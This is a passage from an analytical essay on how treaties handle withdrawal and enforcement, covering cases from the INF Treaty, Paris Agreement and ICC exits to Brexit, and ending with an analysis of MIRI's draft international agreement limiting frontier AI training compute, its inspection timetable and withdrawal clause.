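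The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States had said since 2014 that Russia was testing a cruise missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. In February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal and suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's breach. Russia suspended the treaty too.

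The notice period therefore held back neither side. It was useful mainly as a last chance for Russia to give up the missile, and Russia did not take it. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the kind the treaty had banned. Development had begun in 2017, which was lawful because the treaty did not forbid research. American officials also complained that China, whose position was much like Dalen's, was free to build such missiles because it had never been a party.

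New START, which entered into force in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The two governments used the only extension it allowed in February 2021, days before it was due to expire. In February 2023 Russia accused the United States of not complying and announced that it was suspending its own participation, but promised to respect the treaty's caps. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid. Russia nevertheless freed itself from inspections without using the withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision.

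In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the New START caps for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 before the two governments had agreed to this. A fixed term lets a state escape its obligations without the embarrassment of announcing an exit, since it only has to avoid negotiating a replacement. The other side cannot accuse it of a breach, and no notice period begins.

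Fixed terms worked somewhat better in the Washington Naval Treaty. It was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. The notice period gave the naval powers time to hold a conference on a replacement, though Japan walked out, and it also gave Japan time to plan the battleship *Yamato*.

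### The Paris Agreement and other international bodies

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gases. The agreement's withdrawal clause delayed the exit until almost the end of his term. The agreement had entered into force in November 2016, and countries could not give notice for the first three years. Withdrawal then took effect a year after notice, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after Joe Biden won the presidential election. It rejoined under Biden on 19 February 2021, 107 days later.

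The Paris Agreement's three-year minimum before a state can give notice of withdrawal gave much less protection against the second US withdrawal than against the first. A new three-year period began when the United States rejoined, but it ended in February 2024, before Trump returned to office. He gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. A minimum period of membership can keep a state in an agreement through one hostile government, but only if that government takes office soon after the state joins.

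No other country has left the Paris Agreement. One reason may be that governments can ignore the treaty without penalty, so they don't need to withdraw. Countries were supposed to submit new climate plans in February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by that September.

The Trump administration wanted to leave many international bodies as well as the Paris Agreement. In February 2025 it ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization to which the United States belongs (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of which belong to the United Nations. The list is less sweeping than it looks, because it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations of which the United States is a member.

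The list includes the UN climate convention of 1992, and leaving it could have a lasting effect because only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Biden was able to rejoin Paris with a letter to the United Nations because the United States had never left the convention. If the United States leaves both, a later president will have to rejoin the convention first, which might require the Senate's consent.

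Notice periods have sometimes outlasted the government that gave notice. In July 2020 the Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, at the start of a four-year term, and the United States left a year later. Its third departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, takes effect on 31 December 2026. It rejoined after the first two, in 2003 and 2023, each time under a different president from the one who had withdrawn.

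In democracies, a notice period works best when it spans an election. Whether it does is partly luck, and that timing doesn't help against a government that expects to stay in power.

### The mine-ban withdrawals

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. No state had left it before 2025, when five countries close to Russia gave notice within two months of one another because Russia had never joined and was laying mines across Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a party.

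The convention requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons fully to the other parties and the Security Council, and the five governments did so. Other members and humanitarian groups protested, but nobody imposed a penalty. The clause delayed each exit by six months and exposed it to criticism. During those months, Finland and Lithuania announced that they planned to start producing mines once they were free to.

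Ukraine, which was at war, could not leave because any notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it instead informed the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, and several parties objected that the convention does not allow this. The rule against wartime withdrawal kept Ukraine legally bound but could not make it comply.

The same rule gives a threatened state a reason to leave while it is still at peace, because a government that waits until an invasion to give notice will be bound for the whole war. The drafters wanted the convention to hold when armies were most tempted to use mines, but the rule made peacetime membership riskier for Russia's neighbours, who might have left even without it.

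### Iran and the NPT

As of late November 2026, Iran was still a party to the NPT. On 4 October, a member of the parliament's governing board said withdrawal was on the agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Members had registered ten proposals to leave, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which cites Al Jazeera. By mid-November they were debating both withdrawal and a change in nuclear doctrine, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports.

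Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's committee on national security, said that parliament could pass a law to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty very quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave. The foreign ministry's spokesman replied that they had made no such decision and that Iran would meet its obligations as long as it remained a party. Both statements appear in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

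Iran could easily cite extraordinary events, since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again on 28 February 2026. A withdrawal notice would give the Security Council three months to respond, but Russia and China would probably block new penalties. The United States and Israel could act without the Council and might use the notice as a pretext.

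The three months' notice may also matter less than it did in 1993. After the first attacks, 221 of the 223 Iranian members of parliament present voted for a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, according to Al-Manar's *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*. Iran has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and weapons generally use about 90 per cent. If the stock that inspectors can no longer verify is still usable and there is working equipment to enrich it further, Iran may have done much of the slow enrichment work before it gives notice.

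Iran has stayed in the treaty while keeping inspectors out, which gives it some of the secrecy that withdrawal would bring and still lets it threaten to leave. That threat has not always worked. Iranian officials made it before the Europeans triggered the snapback in 2025, and the sanctions returned anyway.

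## Ways to bar withdrawal or make it costly

Iran can threaten to leave the NPT because the treaty gives every member a right to withdraw. The treaty could instead have forbidden withdrawal, left it unmentioned or penalized it. States have tried all three, but each depends on someone who can still enforce the treaty after the leaving state has stopped cooperating.

### Perpetual union in America

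The thirteen American states' first constitution, the Articles of Confederation and Perpetual Union, took effect in 1781. Its last article declared the union perpetual and required every state's legislature to agree to any change.

That union lasted less than a decade. The Constitution drafted in 1787 allowed nine states to start a new government among themselves. When George Washington became president in April 1789, North Carolina and Rhode Island had not yet joined. Eleven states had in effect left one perpetual union to form another, and nobody used force to stop them. The new Constitution dropped the word "perpetual" and had no provision on leaving.

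In 1860 and 1861 eleven southern states declared that they had left the United States, mainly to protect slavery. South Carolina argued partly that the Constitution was a compact and that northern states had broken it by refusing to return people who had escaped from slavery, which lawyers would now call a material breach. Abraham Lincoln replied in his first inaugural address that even if the Constitution were only a contract, one party could break it but could not lawfully end it without the others. The Vienna Convention's default rule on withdrawal is much the same.

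The Union settled the argument by winning a war that killed between 600,000 and 750,000 soldiers. The seceding states had about 9 million people, more than a third of them enslaved, out of the country's 31 million. If population measured strength, the formula used earlier for Rousseau's federation implies that the other states had to commit more than two-fifths of their strength to win.

The US Supreme Court did not rule on secession until 1869, in *Texas v. White*. The wartime government of Texas had sold US bonds that the state owned, and its post-war government sued to get them back. The Court could hear the case only if Texas was still a state, so the judges had to decide whether it had ever left. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for the majority, argued that the Articles of Confederation had made the union perpetual and that the Constitution then made it "more perfect", so nothing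 could be more clearly indissoluble. He wrote that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

Chase's argument is weak because the framers had replaced the Articles of Confederation through a procedure the Articles forbade. He was also hardly neutral, having raised money for the Union army as Lincoln's Treasury secretary. The Center for the Study of Federalism writes in *Texas v. White (1869)* (2006) that the Court "sided with the victors in the war". If the South had won, a Supreme Court ruling would not have brought Texas back into the Union.

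### Treaties that do not mention leaving

The UN Charter has no provision on withdrawal, although its drafters had agreed that members could leave. Indonesia tried to leave in January 1965, after Malaysia, a neighbour it was fighting, took a seat on the Security Council. Its letter, quoted in the United Nations' *Indonesia*, announced a withdrawal "at this stage and under the present circumstances". Two days later the Indonesian flag still flew at UN headquarters and the country's nameplate was still in the assembly hall, according to the Philippine news site Rappler.

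Indonesia insisted that President Sukarno's decision to leave was irreversible, but General Suharto then took power from him. In September 1966 the new government sent a telegram saying it would "resume full cooperation", and nine days later its representatives were back in the General Assembly. The UN treated the twenty-month absence as a pause in cooperation, so Indonesia did not have to submit a new membership application, which any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed. The Charter's lack of a withdrawal clause had not stopped Indonesia from leaving, but it made it easy for the country to return.

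North Korea met more resistance when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free speech, fair trials and similar rights. It gave notice of withdrawal in August 1997, after a UN human rights body criticised it. The Australian judge Elizabeth Evatt points out in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* that no party had given such notice since the covenant took effect in 1976. In correspondence the United Nations (1997) circulated to the parties, North Korea's foreign minister claimed that his people already enjoyed far more freedom than the covenant required. The UN Secretariat replied that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties agreed.

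The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert group that monitors the covenant, then issued a general comment, its formal reading of the text. The comment, *Continuity of obligations* (1997), applies the Vienna Convention's default rule for treaties without an exit clause.

The committee concluded that no party could withdraw from the covenant. It found no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal. They had put an exit clause in an optional protocol adopted together with the covenant, and a convention on racial discrimination adopted a year earlier had one too, so leaving one out of the covenant was deliberate. The committee also thought that the covenant's nature did not imply a right to leave, because it was not a temporary arrangement. The rights in it belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when their government changes.

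The ruling kept North Korea legally bound by the treaty, but it had little other effect. North Korea sent delegates to defend its record before the committee in 2001. But the committee can't impose penalties, and in 2014 a UN inquiry found that the government was committing crimes against humanity.

When a treaty has no exit clause, the right to leave may depend on negotiating records that few governments consider when they join. Drafters who want to prevent withdrawal would do better to forbid it expressly. That would settle whether states may legally leave, but it would not provide a way to enforce the ban.

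### Britain's exit from the European Union

The European Union's treaties also had no general exit clause until 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty added Article 50. A member may now leave by giving notice, which opens a negotiation on the terms. Its membership ends when an exit agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notice. The other governments can extend the deadline only unanimously and with the leaving state's agreement.

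Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020, after three extensions of the deadline. It kept following most EU rules until the end of that year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a member could cancel its notice without the other members' consent at any time before it left. The NPT leaves open whether a member can do this.

The deadline put most of the pressure on Britain. The EU bought more than two-fifths of British exports, and without a deal British companies would have lost access to the single market overnight. Each of the other 27 members had less to lose. Britain also agreed to pay its share of commitments made while it was a member, which its Treasury first estimated at £35 to £39 billion.

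The lost trade cost Britain far more than this settlement. Before the referendum, the Treasury forecast that leaving with a trade deal would make the economy about 6 per cent smaller after fifteen years than staying in, while a group called Economists for Brexit forecast a gain of about 4 per cent. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, now assumes that leaving will lower productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that it had reduced output by 6 to 8 per cent by 2025. Part of their evidence compares Britain with similar countries, and the results of such comparisons depend on which countries are chosen and how researchers account for the pandemic, which began just as Britain left.

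In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, even a 4 per cent loss is £120 billion a year, hundreds of times the annual total of Hungary's daily fine. Membership benefits can thus raise *L*, the loss from leaving, much more than a court would. Britain still left, because its voters doubted the forecasts or cared more about controlling their own laws. A high *L* deters only people who expect the loss and think it matters. Britain's experience may have persuaded others, since several parties that once wanted to leave the EU, including Marine Le Pen's in France, have dropped the demand.

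### Liability that survives withdrawal

A treaty can also let a state leave but hold it to some duties or penalties afterwards, which is called continuing liability. Under the Vienna Convention's basic version, leaving does not cancel obligations that arose earlier. Article 127 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is more detailed. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The state still owes money due from its time as a member and must cooperate with investigations that began before it left. Its exit does not affect any matter "already under consideration by the Court".

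Burundi, the first country to leave the ICC, gave notice in October 2016. The prosecutor asked for permission to investigate it in September 2017, and the judges agreed before the withdrawal took effect. Burundi therefore still had a duty to cooperate, but it has not done so. Ochoa (2026) reports in *A Not So Clean Break* that killings, torture and disappearances continued there with almost no punishment.

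The Philippines left the Court on 17 March 2019, before the judges authorised a formal investigation in September 2021. In February 2018 the prosecutor had announced a preliminary examination, a first look at the evidence, into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The government gave notice of withdrawal five weeks later.

Duterte's lawyers argued that this was too late. They said the Court could open an investigation only while the Philippines was a member, a preliminary examination was not yet a "matter under consideration", and the one-year notice period gave the prosecutor all the time the treaty allowed. In April 2026, a majority of the appeal judges rejected this argument in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). They accepted that a state must normally be a member when the Court exercises its jurisdiction,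 but held that Article 127 preserves the Court's power over a matter already before it, and that a preliminary examination counts as such a matter. Otherwise a government could escape by giving notice as soon as it learned that the prosecutor was looking into its crimes.

The judges also reasoned that a right to withdraw would mean little if the Court could start new cases against a former member forever. The prosecutor must therefore take up a matter before the withdrawal takes effect, so under this reading the year's notice is the last chance to open an examination. Crimes committed after the withdrawal takes effect are outside the Court's jurisdiction unless another basis for it applies.

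Duterte's trial began on 30 November 2026. He pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity (Khaleej Times, *Philippines ex-leader Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at ICC trial*, 2026). The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors call a sample of a much higher toll (ABC News, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court*, 2026). National police report more than 6,000 deaths during his presidency, and human rights groups put the number at up to 30,000.

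Philippine police, not the Court, arrested Duterte in March 2025, after his family's alliance with the new president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had collapsed. In May 2026 the authorities tried to arrest a second suspect, the former police chief Ronald dela Rosa, but the attempt ended in gunfire in the Philippine Senate. The Times of Israel's *Duterte returns to ICC courtroom as trial for crimes against humanity nears* (2026) reports that dela Rosa was still on the run in September. Continuing liability worked against Duterte because he had lost power and his successors were willing to hand him over.

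Berin's earlier plan to cheat and leave only if the others caught it shows how reliable collection has to be. Let *k* be the chance that they can still impose the penalty after Berin has gone. With the same gain of 10, detection chance of 0.5, loss from leaving of 6 and penalty of 30, the plan is worth

10 − 0.5 × (6 + 30*k*).

This is negative only if *k* is above about 0.47. A penalty that nobody is likely to collect would not change Berin's decision.

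### When an outsider rewards leaving

In July 2026 the United States, which is not a member of the ICC, began a campaign to break up the Court by persuading members to leave. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that the United States had already sanctioned a dozen of the Court's staff because of warrants for Israeli leaders and an investigation of Americans in Afghanistan. Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had asked his country to reconsider its membership.

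Chad, Venezuela, Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan had begun to withdraw from the International Criminal Court between the start of a US diplomatic campaign and late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced their exits in 2025. All seven remain among the Court's 125 members until their notice periods end. Some had grievances of their own. The Court had criticised Tajikistan for failing to arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2025, and that finding stands after Tajikistan leaves. Hungary's parliament cancelled the country's planned withdrawal in May 2026.

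An outsider that offers a state something worth *x* for leaving changes the condition for staying from *g* < *L* to

*g* + *x* < *L*.

A state that would gain 10 and lose 12 by leaving stays in, but an offer worth 3 from a non-member is enough to make it leave. Threats against states that remain have the same effect. A powerful non-member can therefore induce members to leave a treaty made up mostly of weak states, even if the treaty's exit penalties have not changed.

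### Violations before leaving, and goods that must go back

North Korea's exit from the NPT led other governments to look for ways to hold the next state to leave accountable. In September 2009 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which affirms that a state remains responsible for NPT violations it committed before withdrawing. The Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. But the resolution sets no penalty, so the Council would have to agree on one after the notice, and any permanent member could veto it. Nor would the provision on earlier violations apply to a state that followed the rules until it had the skills and fuel it needed for a weapon, and then withdrew.

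Resolution 1887 also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back. A state's main inspection agreement lasts only as long as its membership of the NPT. It could therefore import reactors and fuel for peaceful use, leave, and use them to make weapons without inspectors present. Since the mid-2000s, France, Germany and other governments have proposed that a state leaving the NPT should return or dismantle what it received as a member. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, suggested a weaker rule under which a state's facilities would stay under inspection permanently if it withdrew after the agency had found it in breach. The NPT's members have adopted neither idea. Many governments without nuclear weapons object to new duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

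Some exporters have written such rights into their agreements. A 1978 American law requires most nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States take back what it supplied if the partner tests a bomb or ends international inspections. The law exempts agreements with states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

A clause requiring a state to return supplied goods is harder to enforce than to write. Canada supplied India with a reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from that reactor. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010. When an international consortium abandoned the power reactors it was building in North Korea in 2006, the government refused to let it remove its vehicles and construction equipment.

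A supplier cannot remove equipment from a country that is willing to stop the removal crew, and a reactor that has been running is too radioactive to move quickly. The supplier has more control over goods it has not yet delivered, such as fuel and spare parts, or goods it can disable from a distance, as some researchers propose for AI chips. Even then, another supplier may step in, as France did when the United States stopped sending fuel to India's Tarapur power station.

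### Laws that require parliament's consent

The remaining methods work within the state that wants to leave. If its constitution or a statute requires the legislature to approve a withdrawal, a president or prime minister cannot lawfully withdraw from a treaty alone, and domestic courts and officials enforce the rule.

In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to three, in a case brought by Gina Miller, that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could give notice under Article 50 to leave the EU. The court reasoned that leaving would take away rights people held in British law, which ministers could not do on their own authority. Parliament passed the act within two months. Most members of the House of Commons had opposed leaving, but few were willing to overrule the referendum.

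A similar ruling prevented South Africa from leaving the ICC. The government gave notice of withdrawal in October 2016, after a dispute over its failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited. The following February a court in Pretoria held that the notice was unconstitutional because parliament had not approved it, and the government revoked it in March. South Africa therefore still had a duty to arrest Putin when it hosted a summit in 2023, and he attended by video.

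Philippine senators challenged Duterte's decision to leave the ICC without their consent, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 2021, two years after the withdrawal took effect. Ochoa notes that the court did find that the Philippines still had duties towards the ICC for the period of its membership. Domestic legal limits on withdrawal are much more useful if the treaty's notice period is long enough for a court to rule.

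In December 2023 the United States passed a law that bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars the president from spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal. Marco Rubio, who as secretary of state now leads the campaign against the ICC, was one of the law's main sponsors in the Senate.

It is unclear whether American courts would enforce the 2023 law on withdrawal from NATO. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress after President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, and four justices thought the matter was for politicians to settle. Another statute required the government to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration gave notice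 in 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The 2023 law also would not prevent a president from formally staying in NATO while withdrawing troops or refusing to defend an ally.

The size of the majority that a lock requires matters greatly over time. Suppose each election has a 30 per cent chance of producing a leader who wants to leave a treaty. Without a lock, the chance that the country leaves within five terms is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. With a lock, the chance is still about 56 per cent if the legislature would agree half the time, but about 14 per cent if it would agree one time in ten because the law requires a large majority. The NATO law is less strict than its Senate vote suggests, since a president whose party controls Congress could seek an ordinary act instead.

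### Great powers and weaker states

Two great powers have faced continuing liability, and neither accepted it. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction no longer covered Central America. The court held that the United States had promised six months' notice and must face the case. In 1986 it ruled against the United States and ordered reparations. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and a later Nicaraguan government dropped the claim.

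Russia has behaved similarly since March 2022, when the Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Convention on Human Rights, expelled it for invading Ukraine. Russia remained bound by the convention until that September, and the European Court of Human Rights still decides cases about what it did before then. Russia's parliament passed a law against carrying out the new judgments, and no outside body can force the government to pay.

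Both countries faced the same type of legal duty that helped bring Duterte to The Hague. Unlike the Philippines, they had a government still in power that was strong enough to refuse. A great power's leader might face arrest after losing office, but only if a successor wants to hand him over.

Enforcing a perpetual union would require an army that could defeat the leaving state, and no existing army could defeat a large nuclear power. Rules on returning goods have little effect on countries that make their own, and the American law exempts the nuclear powers. Losing a treaty's benefits can hurt a great power, but only to the extent that it depends on things the other members control and it cannot quickly replace. Even a state that is heavily dependent may still leave, as Britain did when it left the EU despite its reliance on the EU market.

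Domestic locks are the most promising way to keep a great power in a treaty, because its own judges, legislators and officials enforce them. They work only where those people can defy the executive. A lock might therefore delay an American withdrawal, but a Chinese or Russian leader could still leave whenever he chose. Rival governments would notice this difference before signing, and the more constrained side would have reason to ask for an easier exit or some other concession in return.

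Weaker states are easier to keep in an agreement because they depend more on trade, aid and imported technology. The Security Council can also order them to meet obligations they have tried to withdraw from, as it did with North Korea. They can still resist if a great power protects them or if, like North Korea, they are willing to endure years of sanctions.

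## Enforcement and withdrawal in draft treaties on frontier AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI, with fifteen articles and commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, although great powers are the hardest states to keep in a treaty. The coalition would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects a superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

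### What the MIRI draft forbids

Under the draft treaty, parties may not use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model or more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing one. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The main limit is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. People could keep using existing models.

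Every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Parties have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a smaller cluster could not easily break the main limit.

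Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The American plan of 1946 treated possession of an enrichment plant in much the same way. The draft also closes part of the gap left by the Danube judgment, because an undeclared cluster is a breach before anyone has trained a model on it, although an empty data centre awaiting its chips would not be.

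A cap on computation alone would not limit AI capabilities for long, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips.

### Denying chips to non-parties

Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, contribute to a superintelligence. Members may not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-party unless the coalition makes an exception. Other advanced chips also need authorisation. A non-party could still rent computing power inside a member state, where inspectors would monitor its use, but the commentary suggests that members could end this access too.

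The ban is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, the ban penalises states that stay out of the treaty. Unlike a tariff on unrelated goods, it also makes it harder for those states to do what the treaty forbids.

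The penalty would hurt the two leading members least, because China is developing its own chip industry and the United States has Nvidia and close ties to the other suppliers. Taiwan could hardly join as a party, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Read literally, Article I would then bar the world's main producer of AI chips from making them. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

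The draft also guards against a state that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves. Members may sell chip-making machines to each other only with the consent of both leading powers, which may also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

### From fifteen council members to two

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, had the same thresholds but shared power more widely. It gave every party a vote in an annual conference, which would elect ten of the Executive Council's fifteen members. The other five were the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could order an inspection, and nobody had a veto.

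In the November version, the Executive Council consists of the United States and China. Both must agree to every "proactive" decision, and either can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the staff of experts who run the agreement day to day. They can admit other members, though MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" a council of two.

The rules for approving medium-sized training runs also changed. Under the September draft, a developer could proceed if the agency did not reply or ask for more time within thirty days. The November draft requires written approval at the site from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either country can block a run in the other's territory or in a third country such as Brazil.

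The change to the amendment rule matters most to parties other than the United States and China. Under the September draft, any party could block an amendment by rejecting it. Now an amendment takes effect for all parties once the United States and China agree on it. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. India, for example, could join under one set of limits and later have to obey another. It could then complain at a review conference, held every three years, or leave the treaty.

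The head of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The new limit lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it. Under the September version, a majority of the fifteen could have kept it in place.

Scher and colleagues argue that the new structure reflects where power over AI lies and that a small council can respond faster. The structure should also appeal more to the two governments the agreement most needs. They compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no single member of that board can block a finding of violation. The new Council is more like a UN Security Council that had only two members, both permanent.

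### A suspected violation, day by day

Suppose that at noon on 1 March the United States tells China it suspects that a military site in western China contains an undeclared cluster. It must also inform the Council and the head of the technical body. Article XI then sets the following timetable:

1. China acknowledges the message within 36 hours, by midnight at the end of 2 March.
2. It explains the site within five days, by noon on 6 March.
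3. If the explanation does not satisfy the United States, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council has no deadline.
4. Once the Council agrees, China must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could enter by noon on 7 March, six days after the first message. The United States could save most of that time by requesting an inspection straight away, because Article X does not require it to wait for an explanation.

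The Council cannot approve an inspection without China's vote, so China can block one. The United States could do the same if China suspected a site in Nevada. The commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead by default. Even when the Council approves an inspection, the inspected state can reject individual inspectors, and no country has to accept more than twenty inspections a year.

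A formal finding of violation also requires consensus, so the United States or China would have to vote for a finding against itself. The Council's penalties include extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, a call for sanctions and a recommendation that parties take Protective Actions, which can go as far as military strikes. In practice, the Council could impose these penalties only on third countries that neither power wanted to protect. If Berin were the suspect, it would have no vote and inspectors could arrive within a week, but they might never arrive if Berin were China's ally.

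In place of a council that can overrule them, the draft gives the two powers the means to check on each other:

- Each runs its own verification effort with its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body must pass on to both everything it learns.
- No party may hide its activities from other countries' satellites and sensors.
- Parties must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.
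- Inspectors and cameras remain at declared clusters all the time, so nobody needs a vote to look inside them.

If the technical body cannot tell what a declared cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and the text makes no exception for this one.

A party with credible evidence may also take Protective Actions without asking the Council first. The Council reviews them afterwards, again by consensus. Enforcement between the two leading powers therefore depends on what each is willing to do alone. A veto on an inspection would give the other side reason to suspect a violation, though a compliant government might also veto one to protect military secrets.

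### Whether the coalition could act in time

Any of these designs must pass the breakout test: detection, decision and action must together take less than the breakout time.

For AI, breakout time depends largely on how many chips the violator has. The table below assumes, as in the training example at the start, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed. The higher total, 10^26 FLOP, is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard it would be to find a cluster of each size.

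| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the draft's main limit in three days, before the other side had received an explanation. This would not defeat the agreement, because the draft sets the limit well below the level it treats as dangerous. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP and intelligence agencies needed 150 days to find the cluster, the six-day timetable would leave 134 days for the Council's deliberations and for action.

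A large declared cluster leaves less time to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors from a facility with 100,000 chips, everyone would know at once, but the violator would need only 29 days. The other parties would have to agree on a response and carry it out within that time, and the full six-day procedure would use up about a fifth of it.

These margins also shrink as algorithms improve. After three years of unrestricted progress, 10,000 chips could do in 11 days what now takes them 290. The 1,000-chip cluster, which agencies might never find, would need about 107 days instead of eight years. The test therefore depends on the research ban, which may be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a project exploring a different approach to AI might need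 only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

They considered a stricter design that would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to break out. They rejected this design because the world would lose the benefits of current AI, and because they expect monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough.

### Leaving without the chips

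Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration, but a supreme-interests clause lets a state withdraw with twelve months' notice. The withdrawing state alone judges whether its reasons are sufficient, so the United States and China cannot veto its exit.

During those twelve months, the withdrawing state must help the others make sure that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send its large chip clusters and chip-making machines abroad, to a place under Council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say these duties go further than anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. After the state leaves, it cannot easily buy replacement hardware because it is a non-party, and it remains subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence.

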